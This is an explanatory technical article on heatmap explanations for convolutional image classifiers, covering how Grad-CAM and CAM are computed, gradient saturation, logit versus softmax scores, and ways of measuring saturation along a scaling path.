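# Gradient saturation and redundant feature maps in heatmap explanations of convolutional networks

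## How a class score is turned into a heatmap

A heatmap explanation is a coloured overlay on an image that marks the regions that contributed to a classifier's decision. The classifiers here are convolutional neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs to sort new ones into classes such as "tiger cat" or "soup bowl". The network returns one score per class for each image, but the scores do not show which part of the image produced them. An explanation method gives each pixel or region a number, called an attribution, for its share in one chosen score. A plotting routine then maps these numbers to colours, often from blue (low) to red (high).

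People usually want a heatmap because they suspect that a network is relying on the wrong evidence. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) describes a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Most heatmap methods use gradients, which are slopes of the class score. The resulting maps have two known faults, gradient saturation and redundancy among feature maps. Both are easier to understand once you know how the network computes the score.

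*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, August 2026) is a review that calls class activation maps (CAMs) "one of the most widely used visual explanation families" in the field. It collects 57 papers published since 2016 that propose, refine or analyse a CAM method. The search covered a fixed list of publishers and left out papers that only print a CAM as an illustration, so the count is a poor guide to the much larger number of users. Besides explaining classifiers, researchers use CAMs to provide rough labels for training segmentation networks, to outline organs in medical scans, and to explain models that match images with text. The review lists gradient saturation as one of the recurring gaps in gradient-based methods.

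### From image to class probabilities

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides small filters across these grids. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its learned weights, adds up the products and a constant, and writes the sum into an output grid. A 3×3 filter over three colour grids has 27 weights. The filter uses the same 27 weights at every position (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*), so if it responds to an edge in one corner, it responds to the same edge anywhere else.

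The network then applies a rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The resulting grid for filter k is called a feature map, or channel, and is written A^k. A high value in a cell of A^k means that the pattern filter k responds to is present at that location. Pooling layers shrink the maps, typically halving their height and width by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 window, and designers tend to double the number of filters after each halving. Late layers therefore produce many small feature maps. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a classifier used throughout this literature, produces 512 maps of 14×14 cells.

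The closing layers turn the feature maps into scores. Some networks pass all cells through fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Others use global average pooling (GAP), which replaces each feature map by its mean, followed by a single linear layer. Either way the network ends with one raw score per class, the logit y^c, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

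p^c = exp(y^c) / Σ_j exp(y^j)

Logits of 5, 3 and 0 give probabilities of 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. If the second logit falls to 1, the first probability rises to 97.6% even though the first logit stays the same. A class's probability can therefore rise because the evidence for another class has weakened. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* for using logits to generate images typical of a class, and they also computed their heatmaps from the logit.

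### What a gradient measures

The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel, ∂y^c/∂x_i, is the rate at which the logit changes when that pixel changes and all others stay fixed. It answers the question of what a tiny change would do. If the gradient is 0.5, raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.005. For a small change δ to the whole image, the individual effects add up:

y^c(x + δ) ≈ y^c(x) + Σ_i (∂y^c/∂x_i) · δ_i

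Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all these gradients in one backward pass. It starts at the logit and works towards the image, multiplying by each layer's local slope. At a ReLU the slope is 1 where the input was positive and 0 where it was negative, so no gradient passes back through an inactive unit.

The same calculation can stop at a convolutional layer. The gradient ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij then measures how the logit would change if the value in row i, column j of feature map k increased slightly. It depends only on the layers between that feature map and the logit.

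Simonyan and colleagues built the plain gradient map directly from the pixel gradients. For each pixel they took the absolute value in each colour channel and kept the largest:

M_ij = max over colours of |∂y^c/∂x_ij,colour|

The brightest pixels in the map are those where a small change to the input image would affect the class score most. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a pixel whose brightening would raise the score looks the same as one whose brightening would lower it.

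A second formula multiplies each gradient by the value of the pixel:

R_i = x_i · ∂y^c/∂x_i

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel. It was introduced to produce sharper maps, but Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, remark that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself. They offer a better justification for the product. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, x_i times its weight would be exactly what pixel i adds to the score. For a nonlinear network, the product is an extrapolation that assumes the gradient at the actual image would stay the same as the pixel's value went to zero. It also gives no credit to a pixel whose value is zero, whatever its role in the picture.

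### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Pixel gradients tend to look grainy. CAM methods instead take the feature maps of a late layer, multiply each by a channel weight for the class, and add up the results. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain the weights.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the original version for networks that end in GAP and one linear layer. Write w_k^c for the weight that connects feature map k to class c in that layer, and Z for the number of cells in a map. Leaving aside a constant term, the logit is

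y^c = Σ_k w_k^c · (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij

Swapping the order of the two sums gives the class activation map:

M^c_ij = Σ_k w_k^c · A^k_ij

The mean of M^c over all cells equals the logit. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum, so in their notation the cells add up to the logit. The map therefore divides the score exactly among locations, relative to a baseline in which every feature map is zero. This property is called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the output minus the output at the baseline.

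Few networks at the time ended in the required GAP and linear layer, so Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of existing classifiers with these and trained the networks further. This raised the top-1 error on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 object classes, from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. The resulting heatmaps also explain the altered network rather than the original, which matters if the aim is to explain a network already in use.

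Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for surgery. Their method, gradient-weighted class activation mapping, takes the channel weight from the gradient:

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij

L^c = ReLU( Σ_k α_k^c · A^k )

The method runs the image through the network, propagates the logit of a chosen class back to the last convolutional layer, and averages the gradient over each feature map to get that map's weight. It then sums the weighted maps and applies a ReLU, which sets cells with a negative total to zero, because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only evidence in favour of the class. When they left the ReLU out, the error in locating ImageNet objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This error measures how well the heatmap locates the object, which it can do without reflecting what the network used.

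Finally, the software enlarges the small map to the size of the image. For a 224×224 input, each cell of the 14×14 map spreads over a block of 16×16 pixels, which is why these heatmaps look like soft blobs.

A toy layer with two feature maps of 2×2 cells shows the arithmetic. The activations and gradients below are invented.

| Cell | A^1 | Gradient for A^1 | A^2 | Gradient for A^2 | 2·A^1 − 1·A^2 | After ReLU |
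|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

Each channel's weight is the average of its four gradients, which is (3 + 1 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2 for A^1 and (−0.5 − 1.5 − 1 − 1)/4 = −1 for A^2. The weighted sum in the top right cell is 2·2 − 1·1 = 3. Dividing the map by its largest value, 8, gives 1 and 0.375 in the top row and zeros below, so the enlarged heatmap is brightest at the top left and fades to the right.

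Averaging the gradients discards how they vary from cell to cell, which distorts the heatmap at the top right. The gradient of A^1 in that cell is 1, half the average, and the gradient of A^2 is −1.5. Multiplying each activation by the gradient in its own cell gives a total of 2·1 + 1·(−1.5) = 0.5, compared with 12 at the top left. The top right cell would then be almost dark, but Grad-CAM displays it at more than a third of full brightness.

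The problem does not arise in a network with GAP and one linear layer. There the gradient is w_k^c/Z in every cell of feature map k. Selvaraju and colleagues show in an appendix that, before the ReLU, Grad-CAM therefore equals CAM up to the constant factor 1/Z, which rescaling for display removes. With nonlinear layers between the feature maps and the logit, the gradient varies from cell to cell and from image to image, so Grad-CAM is no longer guaranteed to divide the score exactly, as CAM does.

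### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient measures local sensitivity, which is how much the score would change if a pixel or feature map changed slightly. A contribution is the amount of the score that the pixel or feature map accounts for, relative to a baseline. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments, x_1 and x_2, that grow over ten years into a capital of C = 1.05·x_1 + 10·x_2. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for $10,000. Ranking the investments by contribution therefore reverses their ranking by gradient, and both rankings are correct because they measure different things.

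Papers use inconsistent terms for the distinction between sensitivity and contribution. Ancona and colleagues call the two "local" and "global" attribution. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on language models, contrasts "sensitivity" with "saliency" and uses "saliency" to mean contribution, whereas the "saliency map" of Simonyan and colleagues shows sensitivity. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reserves "attribution" for methods that aim at completeness and puts plain gradients in a separate class.

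The slopes in the investment example are constant, but a network's slopes change from one input to the next, so an input can contribute to the output even where the output has no sensitivity to it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the extreme case of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then becomes flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole rise.

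Measuring contribution requires someone to choose a baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method relies on such assumptions and that authors should report them beside the heatmap. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. When one method measures sensitivity and another measures contribution, some disagreement follows from their definitions.

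Grad-CAM combines features of gradient-only methods and gradient times input. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* classifies it as gradient-only, but its formula multiplies an averaged gradient by the image's activations, which brings it closer to gradient times input. Its channel weights are still sensitivities, so an unrepresentative gradient directly affects them, even though a viewer will naturally read the heatmap as a map of contributions.

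An experiment by Birchfield shows that these maps are useful but need careful interpretation. Birchfield trained a small network to tell cats from automobiles after adding a white 5×5 marker to the top left corner of every automobile photograph. The network learned the marker, scoring 98.0% on marked test images and 63.0% on clean ones. On marked images, the brightest point of the plain gradient map fell inside the marker's square 96% of the time, and that of Grad-CAM 100% of the time. Both figures were zero for a network trained without markers, so the maps did expose the shortcut. On clean images, the gradient map still peaked in that corner 56% of the time and Grad-CAM 92%. Birchfield counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, as a sign that it detects the shortcut even when the marker is absent. The gradient map's result can be read as sensitivity, since a change in the corner would have moved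 the score whether or not the corner held evidence for the class.

### The two faults and the order of work

Gradient saturation occurs when the class score has levelled off around the input image, so slightly changing a piece of evidence barely changes the score, even though removing the evidence would. The local gradient then understates how much that evidence contributes, as does any channel weight or product computed from the gradient, so important regions are dim or missing in the heatmap.

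Redundant feature maps carry overlapping evidence for a class, so removing some of them can have little effect on the network's output. They contribute as a group, so a method that assigns one weight to each map may divide the contribution among them, count the same evidence several times, or give each map a weight near zero because the class score stays high without it.

Anyone who has to produce or judge a heatmap can take the work in this order:

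1. Check the network. Its activation functions, its closing layers and the choice between logit and probability determine whether the gradient can become flat at all.
2. Measure the image. A network that can saturate does not do so on every photograph, so compare the gradient with the effect of actually taking evidence away.
3. Look for redundancy. Find out which feature maps in the chosen layer overlap, and whether the score survives the loss of some of them.
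4. Choose a remedy that fits the fault. A better gradient does not by itself merge duplicate feature maps, and merging them does not restore a gradient that has vanished.
5. Test the new heatmap for faithfulness, that is, for how well it reflects what the network used. A neater outline of the object is a separate matter.

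## Checking whether the gradient can saturate

A gradient can saturate only if the score has a flat region. Anyone with the network's code can check for one before looking at any images.

### Two functions that level off

The function mentioned earlier, which rises and then becomes flat, needs only one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 because the ReLU is inactive. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* compares the input x = 2 with the baseline x = 0. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero. Setting x back to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so removing the input shows that the output depends on x even though the gradient is zero.

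A ReLU never levels off for large positive inputs. The output levels off here because the ReLU was reducing it, and the evidence has brought the ReLU's own output to zero, where more evidence has no further effect.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the main paper on the attribution method DeepLIFT, use a network with two inputs:

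h = ReLU(1 − i1 − i2)

y = 1 − h

For inputs of zero or more, this is the same as y = min(1, i1 + i2). At the point (1, 1) the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so h is zero and stays at zero if either input changes slightly. The slope of y with respect to h is −1, but the slope of h with respect to each input is 0, and the product of the two is 0. (One passage of the paper puts the zero in the slope of y with respect to h, which is a slip.) Removing the inputs gives these outputs:

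| i1 | i2 | Output y | Change from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The gradient and the removal of one input at a time both give i1 and i2 no credit, although the two inputs together produce the entire output. Suppose i1 comes from a feature map for a cat's ears and i2 from one for its whiskers, and either is enough for the network to recognise a cat. Because the evidence is redundant, the gradient saturates. Only removing both inputs together reveals that the network depends on them. Methods that measure from a baseline, which a later section covers, give both inputs credit.

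The problem is milder when the inputs only partly overlap. With both at 0.7, their sum is 1.4 and the gradient is still zero, but removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0.7. The two drops of 0.3 add up to 0.6, so they still understate the output of 1.

A gradient can also be zero for evidence the network needs. Shrikumar and colleagues build the function min(i1, i2) from a ReLU, as i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2). At (1, 3) the output is 1, and the gradient is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, because only the smaller input limits the result. Removing either input lowers the output to 0. If the gradient is zero but removing one piece of evidence changes the score, the local gradient fails to reflect that the score depends on it. If the gradient is zero and the score does not change, the evidence may be irrelevant or redundant, and removing several pieces together can distinguish the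 two cases.

### The layer and the closing layers

In a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the logit is a weighted sum of the feature maps' means, plus a constant. Each value A^k_ij occurs once in that sum, where w_k^c/Z multiplies it, so differentiating with respect to it leaves

∂y^c/∂A^k_ij = w_k^c / Z

No activation appears on the right-hand side, so the gradient is the same for a barely visible cat and an obvious one, and it cannot saturate. It also gives the exact effect of a change of any size. For example, setting all of feature map k to zero lowers the logit by exactly w_k^c times the map's mean. These closing layers cannot produce the function min(1, i1 + i2), because it needs a unit that switches off between the feature maps and the logit.

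A small gradient alone is not a sign of saturation, because each feature map's weight is divided among its Z cells. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, produces maps of 7×7 cells, so Z is 49. A feature map with a weight of 0.2 and a mean of 0.5 adds 0.1 to the logit, but the gradient in each of its cells is only 0.2/49, or about 0.004.

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) lists ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as networks of this design. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) adds EfficientNet-B0 and Inception-v3. The result holds only if the feature maps come from after the last activation function and there is nothing nonlinear between the pooling step and the logits. A ReLU between the feature maps and the pooling step would block the gradient in inactive cells. ConvNeXt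 has a normalisation layer between the pooling step and the logits, and MobileNetV3 has a hidden layer there, so global average pooling alone does not guarantee the result.

One can test whether the gradient can saturate, without reading the architecture, by computing the gradient of one class's logit at the chosen layer for two unrelated photographs. If the two gradients match to within rounding error, everything after that layer is probably linear. If they differ, something after that layer is nonlinear and saturation is possible.

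Some networks end in a single fully connected layer without any pooling before it. Each cell then has its own weight, and the gradient in that cell equals this weight for every image. The gradient therefore cannot saturate either, but Grad-CAM's averaging can still attribute the logit to the wrong cells. Draelos and Carin trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 with this ending on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. They measured the distance between each Grad-CAM map and the exact contributions of the cells to the logit. The average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 depending on the network and the class, where zero means a perfect match.

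VGG networks are different. In VGG-16, two hidden layers of 4,096 ReLU units each stand between the pooled feature maps and the logits. With one hidden layer, for simplicity, and with b^c and b_m for constant terms, the logit is

y^c = b^c + Σ_m v_m^c · ReLU( b_m + Σ_k Σ_ij u_m,kij · A^k_ij )

and its gradient is

∂y^c/∂A^k_ij = Σ_m v_m^c · u_m,kij, summed over the active hidden units only

An inactive unit adds nothing to this sum, even if the logit rose because the unit switched off. A single hidden unit with input weights of −1, a bias of 1 and an output weight of −1 reproduces the two-input network up to an added constant. The logit of a VGG network can therefore saturate at the last feature maps. Draelos and Carin note that for networks ending in several fully connected layers, neither Grad-CAM nor their own HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient, is guaranteed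 to highlight only relevant locations.

Max pooling adds another region where the output is flat. In VGG-16, a max-pooling layer follows the last feature maps, and the backward pass sends a gradient to only one cell in each 2×2 window. If two cells in a window are equally active, removing either one leaves the maximum unchanged, as in the two-input network.

Hidden ReLUs can also make a gradient too large, so a gradient well above zero doesn't prove that the attribution is right. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x − 10), a unit that responds only when x is above 10. At x = 10.1, its output is 0.1 and its gradient is 1, so gradient times input gives x an attribution of 10.1, about a hundred times the output.

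The choice of layer matters even in a network with a linear ending. A gradient taken at an earlier layer, or at the pixels, has to pass back through all the convolutional layers and ReLUs in between, and any of these can be flat for a given image. People sometimes apply Grad-CAM to an earlier layer because its feature maps have a finer grid, but the gradient there is no longer guaranteed to be constant. How often gradients saturate has to be measured. Shrikumar and colleagues saw little sign of saturation on handwritten digits.

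### Does Grad-CAM suffer from saturation?

Papers on new heatmap methods often describe saturation as a general weakness of Grad-CAM. Eshghi and colleagues write in their review that its average gradient can "become weak when the model is saturated". Khadka and colleagues say that saturation and noise affect both Grad-CAM and its successor Grad-CAM++. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) attributes incomplete Grad-CAM maps to saturation in activation functions such as the sigmoid or ReLU.

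The claim is true of VGG-16 but false of ResNet-50 for Grad-CAM as Selvaraju and colleagues defined it, with the logit as the score and the last convolutional layer as the target. Khadka and colleagues make this distinction elsewhere in their paper, where they separate networks whose feature maps contribute independently to the logits from networks with hidden ReLU layers, and use the difference to speed up their own method. Dekdegue and colleagues tested VGG-16, MobileNet and ResNet-50 and put their ResNet-50 results first. In their notation, the network's output is a probability, and the gradient of a probability can vanish in ResNet-50, but the cause is the softmax, not a hidden ReLU.

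Whether the gradient can saturate affects what to do about a disappointing heatmap. If Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the logit at the last layer of a ResNet-50 and highlights only a cat's head, a better gradient will not extend the map to the body. The feature maps that respond to the body may have small or negative weights for "cat", in which case the heatmap is correct and the network relies mostly on the head.

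### What softmax does to the gradient

The original Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the logit. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, found implementations that take the gradient of the probability instead. This is easy to do by accident because Keras's ready-made classifiers end in a softmax by default, while torchvision's return logits.

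Differentiating the softmax formula with respect to the class's own logit and to the logit of another class k gives

∂p^c/∂y^c = p^c (1 − p^c)

∂p^c/∂y^k = −p^c p^k

Now write ∂ for the derivative with respect to any one pixel or activation. The chain rule adds up the effects that pass through all the logits:

∂p^c = p^c (1 − p^c) ∂y^c − p^c Σ_k≠c p^k ∂y^k

Because the probabilities add up to one, 1 − p^c equals the sum of the other classes' probabilities. Substituting this sum in the first term gives

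∂p^c = p^c Σ_k≠c p^k (∂y^c − ∂y^k)

The gradient of the probability is therefore a weighted sum of the differences between the target class's logit gradient and those of the other classes. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, derives the same relation for whole heatmaps. Before the final ReLU, a Grad-CAM map computed from the probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the target's logit map and that of each other class.

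To separate the size of this gradient from its pattern, divide each rival's probability by the total for all rivals, q^k = p^k / (1 − p^c). The formula becomes

∂p^c = p^c (1 − p^c) · ( ∂y^c − Σ_k≠c q^k ∂y^k )

The factor in front is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.000001 at 0.999999. It also approaches zero when the probability of the class is close to zero. So the gradient of a probability can vanish in any network and at any layer, including the last layer of a ResNet.

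The factor is the same for every feature map and every cell, so it dims the whole heatmap evenly, and the usual division by the map's largest value cancels it. With exact arithmetic, the displayed heatmap would look the same however small the factor became. But computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, the closest number below 1 is about 1 − 6×10^-8, so the computer stores any probability much closer to 1 as exactly 1. The term p^c (1 − p^c) then becomes exactly zero, which removes the target class from the gradient, though small contributions from other classes may remain. Extremely small numbers can also underflow, meaning that the computer replaces them with zero. Plotting code often adds a small constant such as 10^-7 to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and a map with values far below that constant comes out dark.

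In Cai's example, ResNet-18 gave the correct class a probability above 1 − 10^-15 for a photograph of an axolotl. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when it started from the logit, but not when it started from the probability. Cai attributes the failure to the vanishing gradient. Rescaling would correct a map that was only dimmed evenly, so numerical limits of this kind probably distorted the map when the gradient was small. ResNet-18's final layers are linear, so its logit gradient was unaffected.

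Saturation of the probability also affects methods that do not use the local gradient. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the DeepLIFT paper, gives the example of an output σ(x1 + x2), where σ is the sigmoid, the two-class form of softmax. With both inputs at 0, the output is 0.5. If only x1 rises to 100, the output rises to almost exactly 1 and x1 gets the full credit of 0.5. If both inputs rise to 100, the output is still almost exactly 1, but each input gets only 0.25. In both cases x1 contributes 100 to the logit, so the paper recommends using logits.

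### Logits or probabilities

The argument for using probabilities is based on the network's decision. Cai's example is an image of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. When the target was "tiger cat", Grad-CAM from the logit also highlighted the boxer, but Grad-CAM from the probability did not. A hypothetical network with two classes, whose final layers are linear, shows how this happens. The table omits the common factor 1/Z and assumes that the probability of "cat" is 0.9.

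| Feature map responds to | Weight for "cat" | Weight for "dog" | Channel weight from the logit | Channel weight from the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.27 |
| Fur | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Long muzzle | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.225 |

The long muzzle raises the "cat" logit slightly, so the logit-based heatmap includes the dog's face. But the muzzle raises the "dog" logit much more, which lowers the probability of "cat" and gives the muzzle a negative weight in the probability-based map. The fur raises both logits equally and has no effect on the probability. Fur therefore belongs in a heatmap of the evidence for "cat", but not in one that shows what favors "cat" over "dog".

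Building on the fur example, Lerma and Lucas point out that an activation that raises every logit by the same amount does not affect the classification, yet its logit gradient can be any size. They also point out that training compares the probabilities, not the logits, with the correct labels. For a correctly classified image, the gradient of the training loss equals −∂p^c / p^c, so an activation's whole effect on the loss can be calculated from one probability, but only part of it from a single logit.

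The same property allows someone to change a logit-based heatmap at will without changing the predicted probabilities. Adding any quantity t to all the logits multiplies the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by exp(t), which cancels. This holds even if t depends on the image, in which case the gradient of t is added to the gradient of every logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

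Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried this on VGG19, a deeper relative of VGG-16. They summed the activations in the top left cell of the last pooling layer across all channels, multiplied the total by 10, and added the result to every logit, which left the probabilities unchanged. In their examples, which include a soccer ball and a dog, the Grad-CAM heatmap computed from the logit moved to the top left corner of the image, while the one computed from the probability did not change. Further training would not undo the change to the network, because the added quantity does not affect the loss.

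The averaging formula for Grad-CAM should give a different map, because it adds the same amount to every channel's weight. This brightens every place where the feature maps are active, not just the corner. With either formula, the logit-based map changes although the network's decisions do not.

Because the alteration was deliberate, it shows that logit gradients can mislead, but not how often they do so in ordinary networks. Lerma and Lucas think training could conceivably produce a similar effect unintentionally. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that logit gradients usually look sensible because a logit implicitly models what images of its class look like. Their experiments on small photographs support this, since training that brought the implicit model closer to the real images made the gradients more informative. If they are right, a logit-based heatmap partly shows what is typical of the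 class, which can differ from what led the network to predict that class over the others.

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) provides direct evidence on the two choices by repeating experiments by Wang and Wang, who had proposed starting from the probability. One experiment used nine networks and changed the pixels of ImageNet photographs very slightly in the direction of each gradient. Following the logit gradient raised the logit, whereas following the contrast between the target and its rivals raised the probability and the accuracy.

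In a second experiment, they trained VGG-16 on 200 bird species and chose photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They computed Grad-CAM maps and blurred each photograph except where the map was positive. They then measured each of the top two species' share of their combined probability. The top species' share rose from 0.712 on the original images to 0.747 with the logit-based map and 0.858 with the probability-based map. The second species' share rose from 0.288 to 0.461 and 0.759 respectively.

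These results favour probabilities for close decisions between classes. However, the measure compares two classes, which suits a map built from differences, and the selection of photographs left out the very confident predictions for which the gradient of the probability vanishes.

Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but they accept this limit and concede that Grad-CAM and other methods prone to vanishing gradients may do better with logits. They also suggest using the logarithm of the probability. Its gradient is ∂p^c / p^c, which differs from the gradient of the probability only by a factor that is constant for the image. Grad-CAM maps from the two should therefore look the same after rescaling, and Lerma and Lucas could barely see a difference in their example. Taking the logarithm helps with unlikely classes because it removes the factor p^c, but the factor 1 − p^c remains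 and still vanishes as p^c approaches 1.

### Scores that combine the two

Subtracting the average of all the logits from the target's logit cancels any term added to all of them. Both DeepLIFT papers recommend this correction. In a network with a linear ending, the gradient of the corrected score is the class's weight minus the average weight over all classes, divided by Z. This gradient is constant, so it cannot saturate, and Lerma and Lucas's alteration does not change it.

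Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, apply the idea to Grad-CAM. One of their variants subtracts the mean logit of the other classes from the target class's logit, which gives the same heatmap as subtracting the mean of all logits, up to a constant factor. They compared this variant with Grad-CAM on four ImageNet networks, before and after training each network for one more epoch to push its heatmaps towards the edges of the image. They report that the variant matched Grad-CAM on the original networks and resisted the manipulation much better. Both methods take about 50 milliseconds per map.

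The close match with Grad-CAM also reveals a weakness. Subtracting the mean would hardly remove the boxer from the map for "tiger cat", because with 1,000 classes each rival class makes up only 1/999 of the mean.

Another variant by Piland and colleagues gives more weight to strong rivals. It subtracts the logarithm of the sum of the rivals' exponentiated logits:

Δ^c = y^c − log Σ_k≠c exp(y^k)

The gradient of the log-odds, log(p^c / (1 − p^c)), is the bracket in the softmax formula, ∂y^c − Σ q^k ∂y^k, without the factor that vanishes. The log-odds therefore gives the same heatmap as the probability but stays usable when the network is almost certain. Computing it directly from the logits avoids losing information when the computer rounds the probability to 1. Piland and colleagues nevertheless advise using the mean when there are many classes, because the strongest rival's logit varies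 more from case to case and can make the heatmap noisy.

Cai proposes a score called ReST, for Residual Softmax Target-Class, which adds the logit to the logarithm of the probability:

U = y^c + ln p^c

∂U = ∂y^c + Σ_k≠c p^k (∂y^c − ∂y^k)

The first term keeps the gradient from vanishing, and the second subtracts the contribution of rival classes. In Cai's examples, Grad-CAM with ReST highlighted the axolotl and left out the boxer. The balance between the two terms depends on the network's confidence. In the invented cat and dog network, at a probability of 0.9, ReST gives channel weights of 3.3 for stripes, 2 for fur and 0.25 for the muzzle, so the dog's face would remain faintly visible in the heatmap. At a probability of 0.5, the muzzle's weight is −0.75. For a very confident prediction, ReST reduces to the ordinary logit. It also shares the logit's vulnerability, since adding t to every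 logit adds t to U. Cai used ReST for nearly all of a large benchmark, discussed in a later section.

For the last layer of a network with a linear ending, the log-odds are the better choice for explaining why the network ranked one class above the others. For explaining what supports the class on its own, the logit minus the mean is safer than the plain logit and changes little else. In a VGG network, or at an earlier layer, hidden ReLUs create flat regions that none of these scores removes.

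### Where saturation is possible

In the table, "linear ending" means global average pooling followed by one linear layer, as in ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121. "Last maps" means the final feature maps after their activation function.

| Network | Layer | Score | Can the gradient saturate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ending | Last maps | Logit | No, it is always w_k^c/Z |
| Linear ending | Last maps | Logit minus the mean logit | No, it is constant |
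| Linear ending | Last maps | Log-odds | Not through high confidence, though the weights of the rivals vary with the image |
| Linear ending | Last maps | ReST | Not through high confidence, as it approaches the logit gradient |
| Linear ending | Last maps | Probability | Yes, when it is close to 1 or 0 |
| Linear ending | Last maps | Logarithm of the probability | Yes, when the probability is close to 1 |
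| Linear ending | Earlier layers or pixels | Any | Yes, through the ReLUs in later layers |
| One fully connected layer, no pooling before it | Last maps | Logit | No, but Grad-CAM's averaging can misplace the credit |
| Hidden ReLU layers before the logits, as in VGG-16 | Any feature maps or pixels | Logit, log-odds or ReST | Yes, through the hidden ReLUs |
| Hidden ReLU layers before the logits, as in VGG-16 | Any feature maps or pixels | Probability or its logarithm | Yes, through the hidden ReLUs and the softmax |

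## Measuring saturation on a given image

To find out whether a network saturates on a particular photograph, one can fade the photograph in from a blank image and note where the class score stops rising. Call the blank image x' (the baseline) and the photograph x. The images in between form a straight line, the scaling path:

x(α) = x' + α · (x − x'), with α running from 0 to 1

With a black baseline, α = 0.3 gives the same photograph at 30% of its brightness. The measurement has four steps:

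1. Choose a baseline and check that the logit of the class is lower there than for the photograph.
2. Run the network on 50 or more evenly spaced images along the path. For each one, compute the logit and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Plot the logit and the norm of the gradient against α. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and measures the gradient's overall size.
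4. Find α*, the first point at which the logit has completed 90% of its rise.

*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the threshold α*. If the logit rose evenly, α* would be 0.9. An α* of 0.3 means the last 70% of the path adds only a tenth of the rise. The plot is still necessary because a logit that overshoots its final value and then falls also produces a low α*, even though it has not levelled off.

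For a Grad-CAM heatmap, the path should scale the activations of the feature maps that Grad-CAM uses, starting from zero, and not the pixels, because flat regions in earlier layers do not affect the gradient at those maps. In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, the logit then rises linearly, and α* is 0.9 for every image.

### Integrated gradients

The gradients along the path can also be added up to produce an attribution. Integrated gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proposes, averages each pixel's gradient over the path and multiplies the average by the pixel's distance from the baseline:

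IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂y^c/∂x_i (x(α)) dα

The attributions satisfy completeness. By the chain rule, the slope of the logit along the path is

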